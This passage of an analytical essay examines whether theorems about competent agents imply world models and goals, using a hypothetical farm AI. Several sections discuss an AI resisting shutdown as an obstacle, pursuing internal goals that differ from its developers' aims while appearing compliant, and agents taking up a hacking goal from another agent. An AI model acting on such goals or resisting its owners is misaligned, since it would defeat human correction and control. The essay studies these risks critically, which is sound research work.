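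Nayebi proves that such bets can't reveal the probabilities themselves, because the right bet is the same at 0.6 as at 0.9. To recover them, a tester has to offer an alternative, such as a lottery ticket with a known chance of winning. A system that prefers the bet to a 75% ticket but not to an 85% ticket treats the probability as about 0.8. With ten evenly spaced tickets and no regret, the typical error (the root mean square) is at most 0.05.

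The bets also show when a system needs memory. Suppose the soil sensor reads "dry". If the pump hasn't run today, an hour of pumping has an 80% chance of fixing that. If the pump has already run for an hour, a pipe has probably burst, and the chance is only 20%. A system that remembers only the latest reading has to bet the same way in both situations. If the two situations are equally common, its average shortfall is at least 37.5%, however it bets. A system with much lower regret must have remembered whether the pump had run.

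Nayebi stresses that tasks force a system to make only the distinctions those tasks test. Even a perfect record leaves some distinctions unresolved. For example, if the seedlings died last night with the pump off, knowing how often seedlings survive with the pump on doesn't settle whether these seedlings would have survived with it on.

One of Nayebi's corollaries is more relevant to goals. If the right answer to the same question depends on a hidden condition that persists for a while, a competent system must keep track of that condition. Nayebi compares such internal variables to emotions, which influence an animal's behaviour across many tasks. But the condition is a fact about the system's situation, and the theorem doesn't imply that the system wants anything.

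### Uneven competence and fixed rules

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that this makes a guarantee over every goal unrealistic. They prove that if an agent is not optimal, and responds only to the current state and its goal, no failure rate below 1 can be guaranteed for it at every depth. For instance, if an agent's chance of getting through one step is 99% of the best possible, and a goal repeats that step 500 times, the small shortfall compounds until its chance of achieving the whole goal is less than 1% of the best possible.

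This objection weakens one consequence that Richens and colleagues draw from their bound, which is that for any fixed failure rate below 1, the model becomes arbitrarily accurate as the goals get deeper. But an imperfect agent's failure rate usually rises with depth. Suppose an agent's success, relative to the best policy, halves with every 50 sub-goals. For an outcome with a probability of 0.5, the bound on the model's error then reaches its minimum, about 0.14, at a depth of about 73. The objection applies less to the proof itself, which requires competence at only a small set of either-or goals.

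Lu and colleagues propose to check one transition at a time. An agent that shops on the web may know exactly what happens when it logs in or submits an order, and be wrong about pages it never uses. If it does well on goals that depend only on one transition, its choices reveal that transition's probability with an error of at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

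With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and *n* = 50, this comes to about 0.044. The procedure needs a reference value for the true probability, so it is more useful for checking what an agent knows than for discovering how its environment works. A world model "in pieces" suits narrow AI, which could model its own domain accurately and everything else poorly.

All these results also assume the rules of the environment stay the same. If whitefly becomes resistant halfway through the test, there is no single probability to recover. And the either-or goals require the agent to return to the same state for each attempt, which is possible with a generator but not with a seedling that has died.

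Richens and colleagues accept that when nobody can learn how an environment works, no agent can be sure of meeting their theorem's condition for long tasks. The theorem therefore implies nothing about what a system contains if it copes with such an environment only moderately well, as farmers often do.

### When the environment changes

Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that have one fixed aim and face many changes in their environment. They prove that such an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if its regret stays low under a large enough set of changes. A causal model describes what affects what and can be used to work out the result of an intervention.

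The proof again depends on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose the farm system decides each evening whether to cover the seedlings. Covering them costs 1, and frost on uncovered seedlings costs 10, so it should cover them if the chance of frost is above 10%. A tester wants to know whether the greenhouse's thermal screen affects that chance. She tells the system that the screen will be open tonight, and that with probability *q* a night worker will turn on a heating cable that rules out frost. She then considers higher and higher values of *q*.

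If the system stops covering the seedlings at *q* = 0.8 with the screen open, the chance of frost without the cable is 50%, because 0.2 × 50% = 10%. With the screen shut, the system stops at *q* = 0.5, so the chance of frost without the cable is 20%. The tester learns from the system's decisions alone that opening the screen makes frost more likely. Richens and Everitt show how to extend this to every variable that influences the outcome, and so recover both the diagram of causes and the probabilities.

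The paper applies the theorem to doctors. A doctor may move to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment and have to assess them without first trying out random decisions. To do this well on many different wards, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI that matched this ability would need similar knowledge.

When regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the regret, and the model may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt confirmed that the method works on 1,000 simulated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables. They also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to keep regret low.

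The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must do well under interventions on every variable in the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect that a smaller set of interventions would still reveal part of the model. The theorem also has rare exceptions, in which a variable affects how widely the results vary but not their average, so it never changes the best decision.

The result also requires that the agent's decision can't affect the outcome through the environment. Covering the seedlings meets this condition because it doesn't change the weather, but most of what a farm system does would not meet it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do have such effects.

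### When nobody announces the change

Richens and Everitt's agent is told what has changed. This makes their result stronger in one respect, because an agent that has to find out for itself faces a harder task and so needs at least the same knowledge. But the result doesn't show what an agent has to store while it is finding out.

Yamin and colleagues study agents that receive no such announcement. Suppose two strains of whitefly look identical, but spraying kills only one, and the other has to be fought with wasps. The farm system can learn which strain it has only from experience, for example by spraying one corner and seeing what happens. It must remember the result when it later treats the whole greenhouse.

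Their first theorem shows that if two environments require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must usually be in different memory states when it gets there. Suppose the agent always reaches that state, and its expected loss in each environment is a tenth of the loss from a wrong action. It can then choose wrongly at most one time in ten in either environment, so the distributions of its memory states in the two environments must differ by at least 0.8, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

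A single bit that could fairly be labelled "resistant" would be enough, so this isn't yet a world model. The system wouldn't need even that bit if wasps worked well against both strains. Yamin and colleagues' second theorem also assumes that the memory is good enough to estimate each action's value for a range of test goals, including goals that depend only on the next state. Someone could then decode from the memory roughly what each action would do next. As with Wentworth's theorem, the conclusion depends on how rich the set of goals is.

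### Extracting a model and using one

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the agent's policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. In principle, the farm system could be just an enormous list of entries such as "ten attempts, *k* = 6: red lamp". The tester could still extract the generator's probability from the list, but the tester would do all the arithmetic.

Such a list meets the definition of a world model because someone can use it to predict the effects of actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* likewise notes that people sometimes count a policy as an implicit model. Step 3 also requires that the system itself use its model to choose a response.

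The reply about compression makes it likely that a very general agent uses its model in some way. Cifuentes calculates that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no system could store a separate answer for each. An agent would have to work out its answers from something much smaller, and the transition probabilities are an obvious candidate. But this argument, like the one about the million-row table, depends on limited storage and training, not on the theorem.

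### Where the goals come from

In these theorems, the goals come from outside the agent. Wentworth's regulator learns its task from the later data, Richens and colleagues' agent receives each goal as an input, and Nayebi's tester chooses the bets. Richens and Everitt start from a fixed measure of success and define agents as goal-directed systems before proving anything about them.

The theorems therefore run in the opposite direction from step 4, which starts with a model and derives goals. The proofs don't require the agent to keep a goal once the next one arrives. To count as competent, the same system may have to commit to "at most six starts" in one test and "more than six" in another.

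The same model can also be used to pursue very different goals. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model of an environment is enough to find a good policy for any measure of success that depends on the same variables. For example, a model accurate enough for keeping the tomatoes alive through a January power cut could also be used to find the quickest way to freeze them.

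## What it means for a system to have a goal

Step 4 of the cybernetic argument holds that a system that uses a model to keep an outcome steady against new obstacles is pursuing a goal. Under some definitions of "goal" this is true of almost anything. Under others, we would have to look inside the system to find out. Five cases help to separate the definitions:

- a thermostat that keeps a room at 21 °C
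- a chess engine, which searches through possible moves and plays the most promising one
- a pure predictor of text, meaning a language model that gives the probability of each possible next word and does nothing else
- the farm system, with the instruction "fill this week's orders"
- a plant breeder who has wanted since the age of twelve to produce a tomato that never gets blight

### Feedback towards a target

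The cybernetic definition came out of the Second World War. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device did not succeed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of negative feedback, which acts to close the gap between the current state and a target.

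*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) defines a goal as a final condition in which an object reaches a definite relation in time or space to something else. A torpedo that homes in on a ship has a goal in this sense. A clock doesn't, even though its maker built it for a purpose, because its hands have no final position to reach.

Rosenblueth and his co-authors called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal, and they admitted that this was vague. They therefore reserved "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback, where the remaining error determines what the object does next. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for the snake to correct. In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff similarly proposed that a response counts as goal-directed only if it would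 suit a range of circumstances and not just the ones that occurred, which excludes a lucky hit.

The thermostat meets the feedback definition, as does any regulator that works by correcting errors. The farm system, the breeder and the chess engine also meet it. The farm system keeps working while orders remain unfilled, the breeder tries another cross when one fails, and the chess engine adjusts its play after each of its opponent's moves. Only the text predictor fails, because after training it receives no signal about whether its predictions were right.

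Step 4 is true on this definition, but it can't support step 5, because a system such as a thermostat can have a goal and still be a tool.

### A description that helps to predict

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different test, known as the intentional stance. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) summarizes it as the view that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. For example, someone playing against a chess engine could work out its next move from the source code with pencil and paper, but it is much quicker to ask which move would help the engine win.

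*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* defines a system's behaviour as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works by treating the system as something that picks the best actions for a goal. The behaviour of a robot that only twitches does not meet this definition, because a program that always predicts another twitch is shorter than one that models the world and works out which actions would best serve a goal of twitching.

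A commenter objects that this definition is too broad to show that AI is dangerous. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't fear a laptop takeover. The definition also counts mice as goal-directed, and mice are not dangerous.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, defends the intentional stance for AI agents. Levine agrees with critics that calculators and compilers don't have goals and only their operators do, but points out that when an AI agent books the wrong flight, even the operator asks what it was trying to do. Similarly, if the farm system suddenly orders 400 litres of diesel, the owner will understand the order faster by thinking about generators and deliveries than by reading the system's code.

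The goals that help us predict the text predictor's output usually belong to the imagined writer rather than to the model. If the text so far is the first half of a ransom note, for example, the next words will probably serve a kidnapper's aims, and we can predict them by thinking about those aims.

The observer also has some freedom in choosing the goal, which in Virgo and colleagues' theorem is a set of good outcomes. An engineer might take this set from a robot's specification, while a biologist might choose it to represent a hypothesis about how an animal evolved. Virgo and colleagues add that the choice isn't arbitrary, because the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system. An observer could say that the thermostat aims to keep the room between 19 and 25 °C, or between 15 and 30 °C, but not that it aims to keep the room below 10 °C.

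### A utility function that fits the behaviour

Economists and decision theorists usually represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied choices between lotteries, where one lottery might be a 60% chance of a tomato crop and a 40% chance of nothing. They considered people who can rank any two lotteries, whose rankings never go round in a circle, and who meet two further technical conditions on how preferences respond to probabilities. They proved that for any such person there is a utility function whose expected value is higher for whichever lottery the person prefers.

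The theorem allows us to infer utilities from choices. If the farm's owner is indifferent between a guaranteed basil crop and the lottery above, and we give tomatoes a utility of 1 and no crop a utility of 0, then basil has a utility of 0.6. The theorem doesn't limit which outcomes can have high utilities, so an owner who liked bare soil best could also satisfy its conditions.

Writers on AI use this and similar results, often called coherence theorems, to argue that a very capable system will maximize expected utility. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the standard example of someone with circular preferences among pizzas. They swap slices, paying a penny along the way, until they have their original slice again. This is a dominated strategy, meaning that another strategy (here, keeping the slice) would have done strictly better. According to the argument, a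 capable system would not waste resources this way.

*There are no coherence theorems* argues that the theorems people cite don't show that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume their conditions and don't prove that violating one leaves an agent worse off. Suppose a farm's AI system has no ranking between a crate of tomatoes and a crate of basil. It might swap the tomatoes for the basil, then pay one euro to swap back. But it can avoid this loss by refusing any offer that is worse than something it has already given up. It still doesn't maximize expected utility, because it can't rank every pair of options.

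A more basic objection dates from 2018. Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, showed that every policy maximizes some utility function. If *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is an action, the function is

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A utility function can assign a score of 1 at every step to whatever the system does anyway, and less to any other behaviour. The systems in all five cases therefore maximize a utility function, and so does the twitching robot. A proof that a capable system maximizes *some* utility function doesn't show whether it has goals in a sense that should worry anyone. Shah was arguing against the claim that intelligence alone implies goal-directedness. He left open whether people will choose to build goal-directed systems.

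His construction relies on a utility function that can reward individual actions. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* instead assumes that utility depends only on how things end up. Suppose a robot can drive to any of three greenhouses at each step but always stays where it is. If staying in the first greenhouse is optimal, the first must be at least as good as the second, because the robot could have ended up in the second. If staying in the second is also optimal, the second must be at least as good as the first. The same is true of every pair, so this policy is optimal only if all three greenhouses are equally good, which means the robot has no preference about where it ends up.

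In general, if contradictory choices of this kind link all the final states together, the policy fits only a constant utility function over those states. Otherwise, it also fits at least one that isn't constant. The thermostat avoids the contradiction because it moves cold and hot rooms towards the same temperature. The chess engine avoids it because it prefers won positions however the game started.

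This is a good reply to Shah about utility functions, and it captures what people usually mean by a goal. But the result depends mostly on the restriction to final outcomes. A commenter on the post asked why we should expect a superintelligent system to have preferences over outcomes that we find natural, and the theorem doesn't show that it would. The proof also fails if the system can't see the current state, as on a farm with hidden whitefly eggs.

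Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker link. She defines goal-directed AI as AI that consistently does "whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely", and argues that coherence pushes systems towards goal-directedness but doesn't guarantee it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Such a push would matter for step 4, but its strength depends on how a system is trained and what it already prefers.

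### Scoring goal-directedness

The definitions so far mostly classify a system as either having a goal or not. MacDermott and colleagues turn Dennett's idea into a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function, *U*, than by guessing at random.

To do this, they need to know how something that pursues *U* with limited skill would behave. For a single decision, they assume that it takes action *d* in situation *s* with probability

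$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d,s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U \mid d',s]}}$$

When β is 0, all actions are equally likely. As β rises, the best action becomes more and more likely. If there are *n* possible actions and the system's actual policy is π, the score is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

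with natural logarithms.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best fit is β = log 2, which gives the move towards the cheese a probability of 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for random guessing. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions.

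A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because β can be negative. This is a general problem with inferring goals from behaviour. In a 2020 episode of the podcast AXRP, Rohin Shah agreed that someone who perfectly pursues one reward behaves exactly like someone who does as badly as possible at pursuing the opposite reward. Telling them apart takes further assumptions.

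The score also depends on what the observer counts as the target. Suppose the owner asks the farm system for the green lamp half the time and the red lamp the other half, and it always obeys. An observer who looks only at the lamps sees an apparently random sequence and gives a score of 0. If the observer includes the owner's request in the target, the score rises to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues likewise point out that the goal-directedness of agents that take instructions shows up fully only when the target includes the instruction.

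At the other extreme, any system that never chooses at random gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would reveal little. If the target is something in the world that the text can't affect, the score is always 0.

MEG measures how much evidence a system's behaviour provides that it has a goal, so a higher score doesn't imply a more ambitious goal. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal region without falling off a cliff. When they made the region larger, the best policy's score fell, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of a goal. The maximum possible score also depends on the number of decisions. A thermostat that chooses between "on" and "off" once a minute could score up to 1,440 × ln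 2, or about 998, in a day. A chess engine that makes 40 moves, each from 30 legal ones, could score at most 40 × ln 30, or about 136.

### Changing what the actions do

A score based on what a system does can't rule out accidental success. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at stopping water, but we wouldn't say it is trying to. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a causal test to exclude such cases. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

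Their example is a mouse on ice. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse goes the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Choosing right therefore gets it the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. An experimenter then starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse switches to choosing left, the cheese is a reason for its choice. If it keeps choosing right, its earlier success doesn't show that it was after the cheese. Unlike a mouse that switches, the rock doesn't respond when the pipe is made wider.

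The thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the device on in a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the system's behaviour. The training process adapts to a changed environment, but the policy it produces is usually frozen once training ends.

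The breeder passes because she would change her methods if she learned that blight spread differently. The farm system passes if it changes its plan when the owner tells it that two valve labels have been swapped. A chess engine passes if its search uses rules that someone can edit, because it will then look for moves that win under the new rules. The text predictor fails because it would give the same probabilities for the same text even if people started acting on its predictions, giving its outputs new effects.

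Of these tests, this one best fits the ordinary idea of trying to achieve something. But it doesn't distinguish the farm system, which will switch to other work when the owner asks, from the breeder, who has kept the same aim for decades.

### Attributed, supplied and internal goals

To draw that distinction, we have to ask where the goal is and how long it lasts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, give two reasons why behaviour alone may not answer these questions. A system may have the goal but keep failing because it lacks the ability, and one with a different internal goal may behave as its developers want for as long as that serves its own goal.

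An attributed goal is a target that an observer ascribes to a system to describe its behaviour. An observer can ascribe one to any of the five systems, though it would rarely help describe the text predictor. A supplied goal is a target that the system receives as an input and that someone can replace. An internal goal is a target represented inside the system, which the system uses to choose its actions and keeps from one task to the next. A system that plans chooses its actions by predicting what different ones would lead to and comparing the results with the target.

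The same target can be more than one kind of goal. If the farm system kept buying basil seed after the owner cancelled the basil, a supplied goal would have become an internal one.

Four other properties affect how risky a goal is: how much of the world it covers (scope), how far ahead it reaches (time horizon), whether it persists across tasks, and whether the system resists attempts to change the goal.

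| System | Goal | Scope | Time horizon | Persists across tasks? | Resists change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Supplied by the dial | One room | The current reading | It has only one task | No |
| Chess engine | Internal: to win | One board | One game | Yes | No |
| Text predictor | At most attributed | None | None | No | No |
| Farm system | Supplied by the owner | One farm | Until Friday | Not if it works as intended | Not if it works as intended |
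| Plant breeder | Internal: a blight-proof tomato | Tomatoes everywhere | Decades | Yes | Probably |

An internal goal can be harmless. The chess engine, for example, aims to win every game, but its goal concerns only the board, and its owner can close the program in the middle of a game.

Goals supplied from outside a system can still do damage. Levine reports that in July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, and that the goal came from another AI agent, not a human. Being able to replace a system's goal helps only if the right people control which goals it is given.

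A system's time horizon is also harder to infer from behaviour than the table suggests. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant target only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for goal-directedness towards that state as towards the target. For example, an agent that cares about next week's orders, and can affect them only through tomorrow's stock, will look at least as directed towards the stock as towards the orders. Strong evidence of a goal for tomorrow is therefore not enough to tell whether the agent cares about anything later.

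Evaluators have begun to grade several of these properties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari, based partly on American case law about intent, that covers purpose, foresight, proactive behaviour and commitment over time. Systems that only react are at the lowest level of purpose. A system's resistance to adversarial attempts to redirect it is part of the evidence for a stable goal. The owner of the farm system would want it to ignore a forged email about the basil but obey a phone call from her. A test of resistance therefore has to record who is asking for the change, or it won't distinguish a reliable tool from a disobedient one.

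*A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that most current AI systems respond to prompts without keeping stable goals between interactions. This finding describes today's systems, so it can't show what open environments will eventually require.

### Models without goals, and goals without models

Rosenblueth and his co-authors already treated prediction as optional for pursuing a goal. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be, while an amoeba follows the source it is reacting to and shows no sign of predicting where it will go. The thermostat is like the amoeba because it has a definite target but almost no model.

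The text predictor is the reverse. Representing how frost, heating and seedlings affect one another helps it predict what comes next in a farming manual. Arghal and colleagues cite a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, not to win. It developed an internal representation of the board, which influenced its predictions.

Training adjusted the predictor to make its predictions more accurate, but that alone doesn't show that the finished network aims at accuracy. We would need further evidence, for example that the network chooses outputs that make the world easier to predict. A network that just gives the probabilities it has learned doesn't do this, however good its model is.

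Models and goals can also go wrong separately. Levine points out that a drone with the harmless goal of delivering a pizza is still dangerous if its map marks a motorway as the delivery address.

Developers can add a goal to a predictor without changing its model. If they run a language model in a loop and pass it an instruction, it becomes part of an agent like the farm system, with the same knowledge of frost and seedlings as before. The agent's goal comes from the instruction, which the owner can replace.

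## Does coping with the unexpected require a goal?

Step 4 of the cybernetic argument moves from having a model to pursuing a goal. If a goal is only a target that a system uses feedback to reach, the step is true but trivial, since even a thermostat has a goal in that sense. Step 5 requires internal goals, which a system keeps from one task to the next, and the theorems behind steps 2 and 3 don't show that a system has such goals.

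### Where the theorems get their targets

Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference involving a world model, a goal and a policy. Each derives one of the three from the other two. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and a model. Their own theorem recovers the model from a policy and its goals. Step 4 requires inferring a goal from a model alone, but the same model is compatible with many different goals.

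The other theorems either take a target from outside or do without one.

| Theorem | What counts as success | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Conant and Ashby | A steady outcome | Nobody, since any steady outcome will do |
| Wentworth | High expected utility in whichever task comes up | Whoever sets the utilities and tasks |
| Virgo and colleagues | Staying within the good set | The observer |
| Richens and colleagues | Achieving each goal nearly as often as the best policy | The tester |

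The competence that Richens and colleagues assume even counts against some internal goals. Suppose the farm system always kept the water tank full, whatever anyone asked for. It would fail every time the owner asked for an empty tank, so the theorem wouldn't apply to it. If the best policy always achieves a goal, a system with a failure rate of at most 0.1 could put its own conflicting preference first no more than one time in ten. Competence at many supplied goals is therefore evidence of flexibility rather than of one fixed goal. The system could still have some internal goals, though, and act on them when several actions served the owner equally well or when it had no task.

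Defenders of step 4 therefore add premises about what long tasks require or what training produces. We can test these premises with an example from the farm. The owner has told the system to fill this week's orders by Friday. On Tuesday, the firm that supplies the tomato boxes goes bankrupt, and the system has no instructions about boxes.

### Returning to the target

In 2023, AI was still poor at long tasks such as novel engineering projects, and it didn't seem to want much. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), argued that these were more or less the same fact. His argument runs roughly as follows:

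1. Long tasks in a large and surprising world run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. A system that reliably completes such tasks must return to its target after each obstacle. If every obstacle sent it off towards something else, it would rarely arrive.
3. Returning to a target despite many kinds of obstacle is what it means to "want" something in a behavioural sense.
4. So a system that is good at such tasks will want things in that sense.

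Soares uses the example of a blender, adapted from Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody would normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to talk about its goals. Soares makes no claim about feelings or internal machinery.

The argument works well for the boxes. A system that keeps reordering from the bankrupt firm won't fill the owner's orders. A better one tries a second supplier, learns that the supplier can't deliver until Monday, and borrows crates from a neighbour. No one told it to do any of this, and the only thing its actions have in common is that they help get the tomatoes out by Friday. Without a target to return to, it would have no reason to get crates rather than anything else.

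However, the system only needs to keep the target until Friday. Soares makes two further claims, which he says he either argues for even less or only infers. One is that the system's real target probably won't be the one its developers trained it on or asked for. The other is that once a system is good at removing obstacles, people who try to shut it down will be another obstacle.

Whether the second claim follows depends on how the system represents its target. Opening a window and turning down the dial both affect a room's temperature, but a thermostat counteracts only the open window, because the dial sets its target. An owner's cancellation could be like the window or like the dial. The table gives three targets the farm system might have.

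| Target | The boxes run out | The owner cancels on Wednesday | After Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| This week's orders are filled | Finds other boxes | Tries to fill them anyway | Stops |
| The owner's current request is met | Finds other boxes | Stops | Waits for a request |
| The farm fills as many orders as possible, for ever | Finds other boxes | Tries to fill them anyway | Carries on |

All three systems deal with the bankrupt supplier in the same way, so their resourcefulness on Tuesday is no evidence of what they would do on Wednesday or the following week. Soares's argument establishes that a system will persist within a task. To show that it would also have aims beyond the task, or resist its owner, he needs a further premise about the kind of target that training is likely to produce.

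He supports that premise with an analogy to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and the admiration of friends. Those desires led to descendants in the environment where they evolved, but birth control let people pursue them while having fewer descendants. The analogy shows that a selection process can produce wants that differ from the standard it selects by. It is weaker evidence about systems that take instructions, because our ancestors were never selected for switching to new goals they were given.

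### How much wanting, and whose

Commenters on Soares's post disagreed about whether language models that receive a goal in a prompt want anything. One objected that success at long tasks doesn't imply wants, since a different prompt would change the target. Another replied that such models do want things, at least when they run in a loop that lets them act, and that wanting is a matter of degree. They disagreed partly about what "want" means. The farm system wants to fill the orders in Soares's sense, and its owner can change what it wants with a sentence.

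Soares also treats wanting as a matter of degree, but there are differences that matter here that a single scale doesn't capture. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) divides agency into six properties that a system can have to different degrees: awareness of itself as part of the world, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, concern for large or distant effects, unity behind a single plan, and flexibility when circumstances change. Finding crates takes planning, flexibility and some attention to outcomes, but hardly any concern for distant effects and no self-awareness. So a system can become much better at handling failed suppliers without gaining much of the properties that would make it dangerous.

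Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, on the book's website, building AI that can do sufficiently impressive things will tend to make it want things, meaning that it will steer reliably towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. *The Road to Wanting*, on the same site, describes a thermostat as only a first step towards wanting, because it doesn't predict consequences, search through possible actions or learn from results.

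This account avoids the charge of triviality because it requires much more than feedback. But it still describes how a system pursues a target, and the farm system could predict, search and learn all week for a target that changes on Monday. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says that an AI bent on destroying humanity could certainly do so, but questions whether we should reason about AI as though it had preferences. We probably should reason about the farm system that way, at least for the week, because doing so helps to predict the call to the neighbour.

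A later reviewer of Soares's post found its main point correct but obvious, and complained that it didn't mention the best counterarguments. The reviewer did think one consequence deserved attention. People worried about AI are reassured when a model doesn't try hard to achieve long-term goals on its own, but investors who hope for an AI that can found and run companies see this as a defect, and fixing it would remove the reassurance.

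The reviewer also described three ways such a system might still be safe. It might want to finish its task but also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to put integrity first when the two conflict. Its desire to finish the task might take a form that doesn't extend to turning on its owners. Or people might not build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. On the farm, the first case would be a system that looks hard for boxes but won't steal them from the neighbour's barn. Coping with the bankruptcy doesn't require that system to sacrifice everything else to fill Friday's orders.

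### Why training might produce search

A different argument for step 4 concerns what happens inside a network. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, whereas its designer was one because they searched through possible designs. Training also searches, through possible settings of a network, and most of the networks it finds need not search for anything themselves. When training finds a network that does run its own search, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

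Some researchers argue that training on sufficiently varied tasks tends to produce networks with objectives of their own. They reason that training can shape a network only so much, and that learning separate habits for a great many situations uses up this capacity. A single search procedure can handle all of those situations, but it needs an objective by which to compare plans.

Hubinger and colleagues express the trade-off in a simple model. Suppose training has a total amount of optimization power P to spend on N kinds of situation. If it spends *x* on a search procedure, the search contributes f(x) in every situation. Training divides the rest equally among habits that each suit one situation. Each situation then receives

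$$\frac{P-x}{N} + f(x)$$

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the second doesn't, so it becomes better to devote more resources to search. For example, suppose P is 1,000 and search contributes the square root of the resources training devotes to it.

| Kinds of situation | Best amount to spend on search | Help per situation | Help per situation without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 102.5 | 100 |
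| 50 | 625 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 31.6 | 10 |

With ten kinds of situation, search is barely worth having. With a hundred, the best network has no stored habits at all.

The bankruptcy shows why this is plausible. A stored habit such as "when boxes run low, reorder from the usual firm" fails on Tuesday, but a system that searches through ways of getting tomatoes to customers will find the crates. In the model, however, each habit is useful in only one kind of situation. "If a supplier fails, try the next one on the list" works for boxes, seed, diesel and most other things a farm buys. If every habit helped in ten of the fifty situations, the best amount of search would fall from 625 to about 6. The amount of search that varied tasks produce therefore depends on how well simple habits carry over between tasks.

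Stored answers can also work well when the search for them was done beforehand. Chess endgame tables record the result of best play for every position with a few pieces left. A program that looks up its moves in such a table plays those endings perfectly without searching for a plan, because computing the table was the search. Training could likewise store the results of a search in a network that does no searching itself. That is less likely for the farm, which has far more possible situations than training could cover.

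Wentworth compared this argument to his own theorem, suggesting that a limit on stored information can force a system to use a model in much the same way that it can force one to contain an optimizer. He proved only the part about the model, and only for a regulator that already had an objective.

Even if the farm system searches, it could get its objective from the owner's message each week. It would then represent "this week's orders are filled" while it compared suppliers, and something else the week after. The argument for search supports a general procedure for pursuing targets, which is compatible with the targets being supplied from outside the system.

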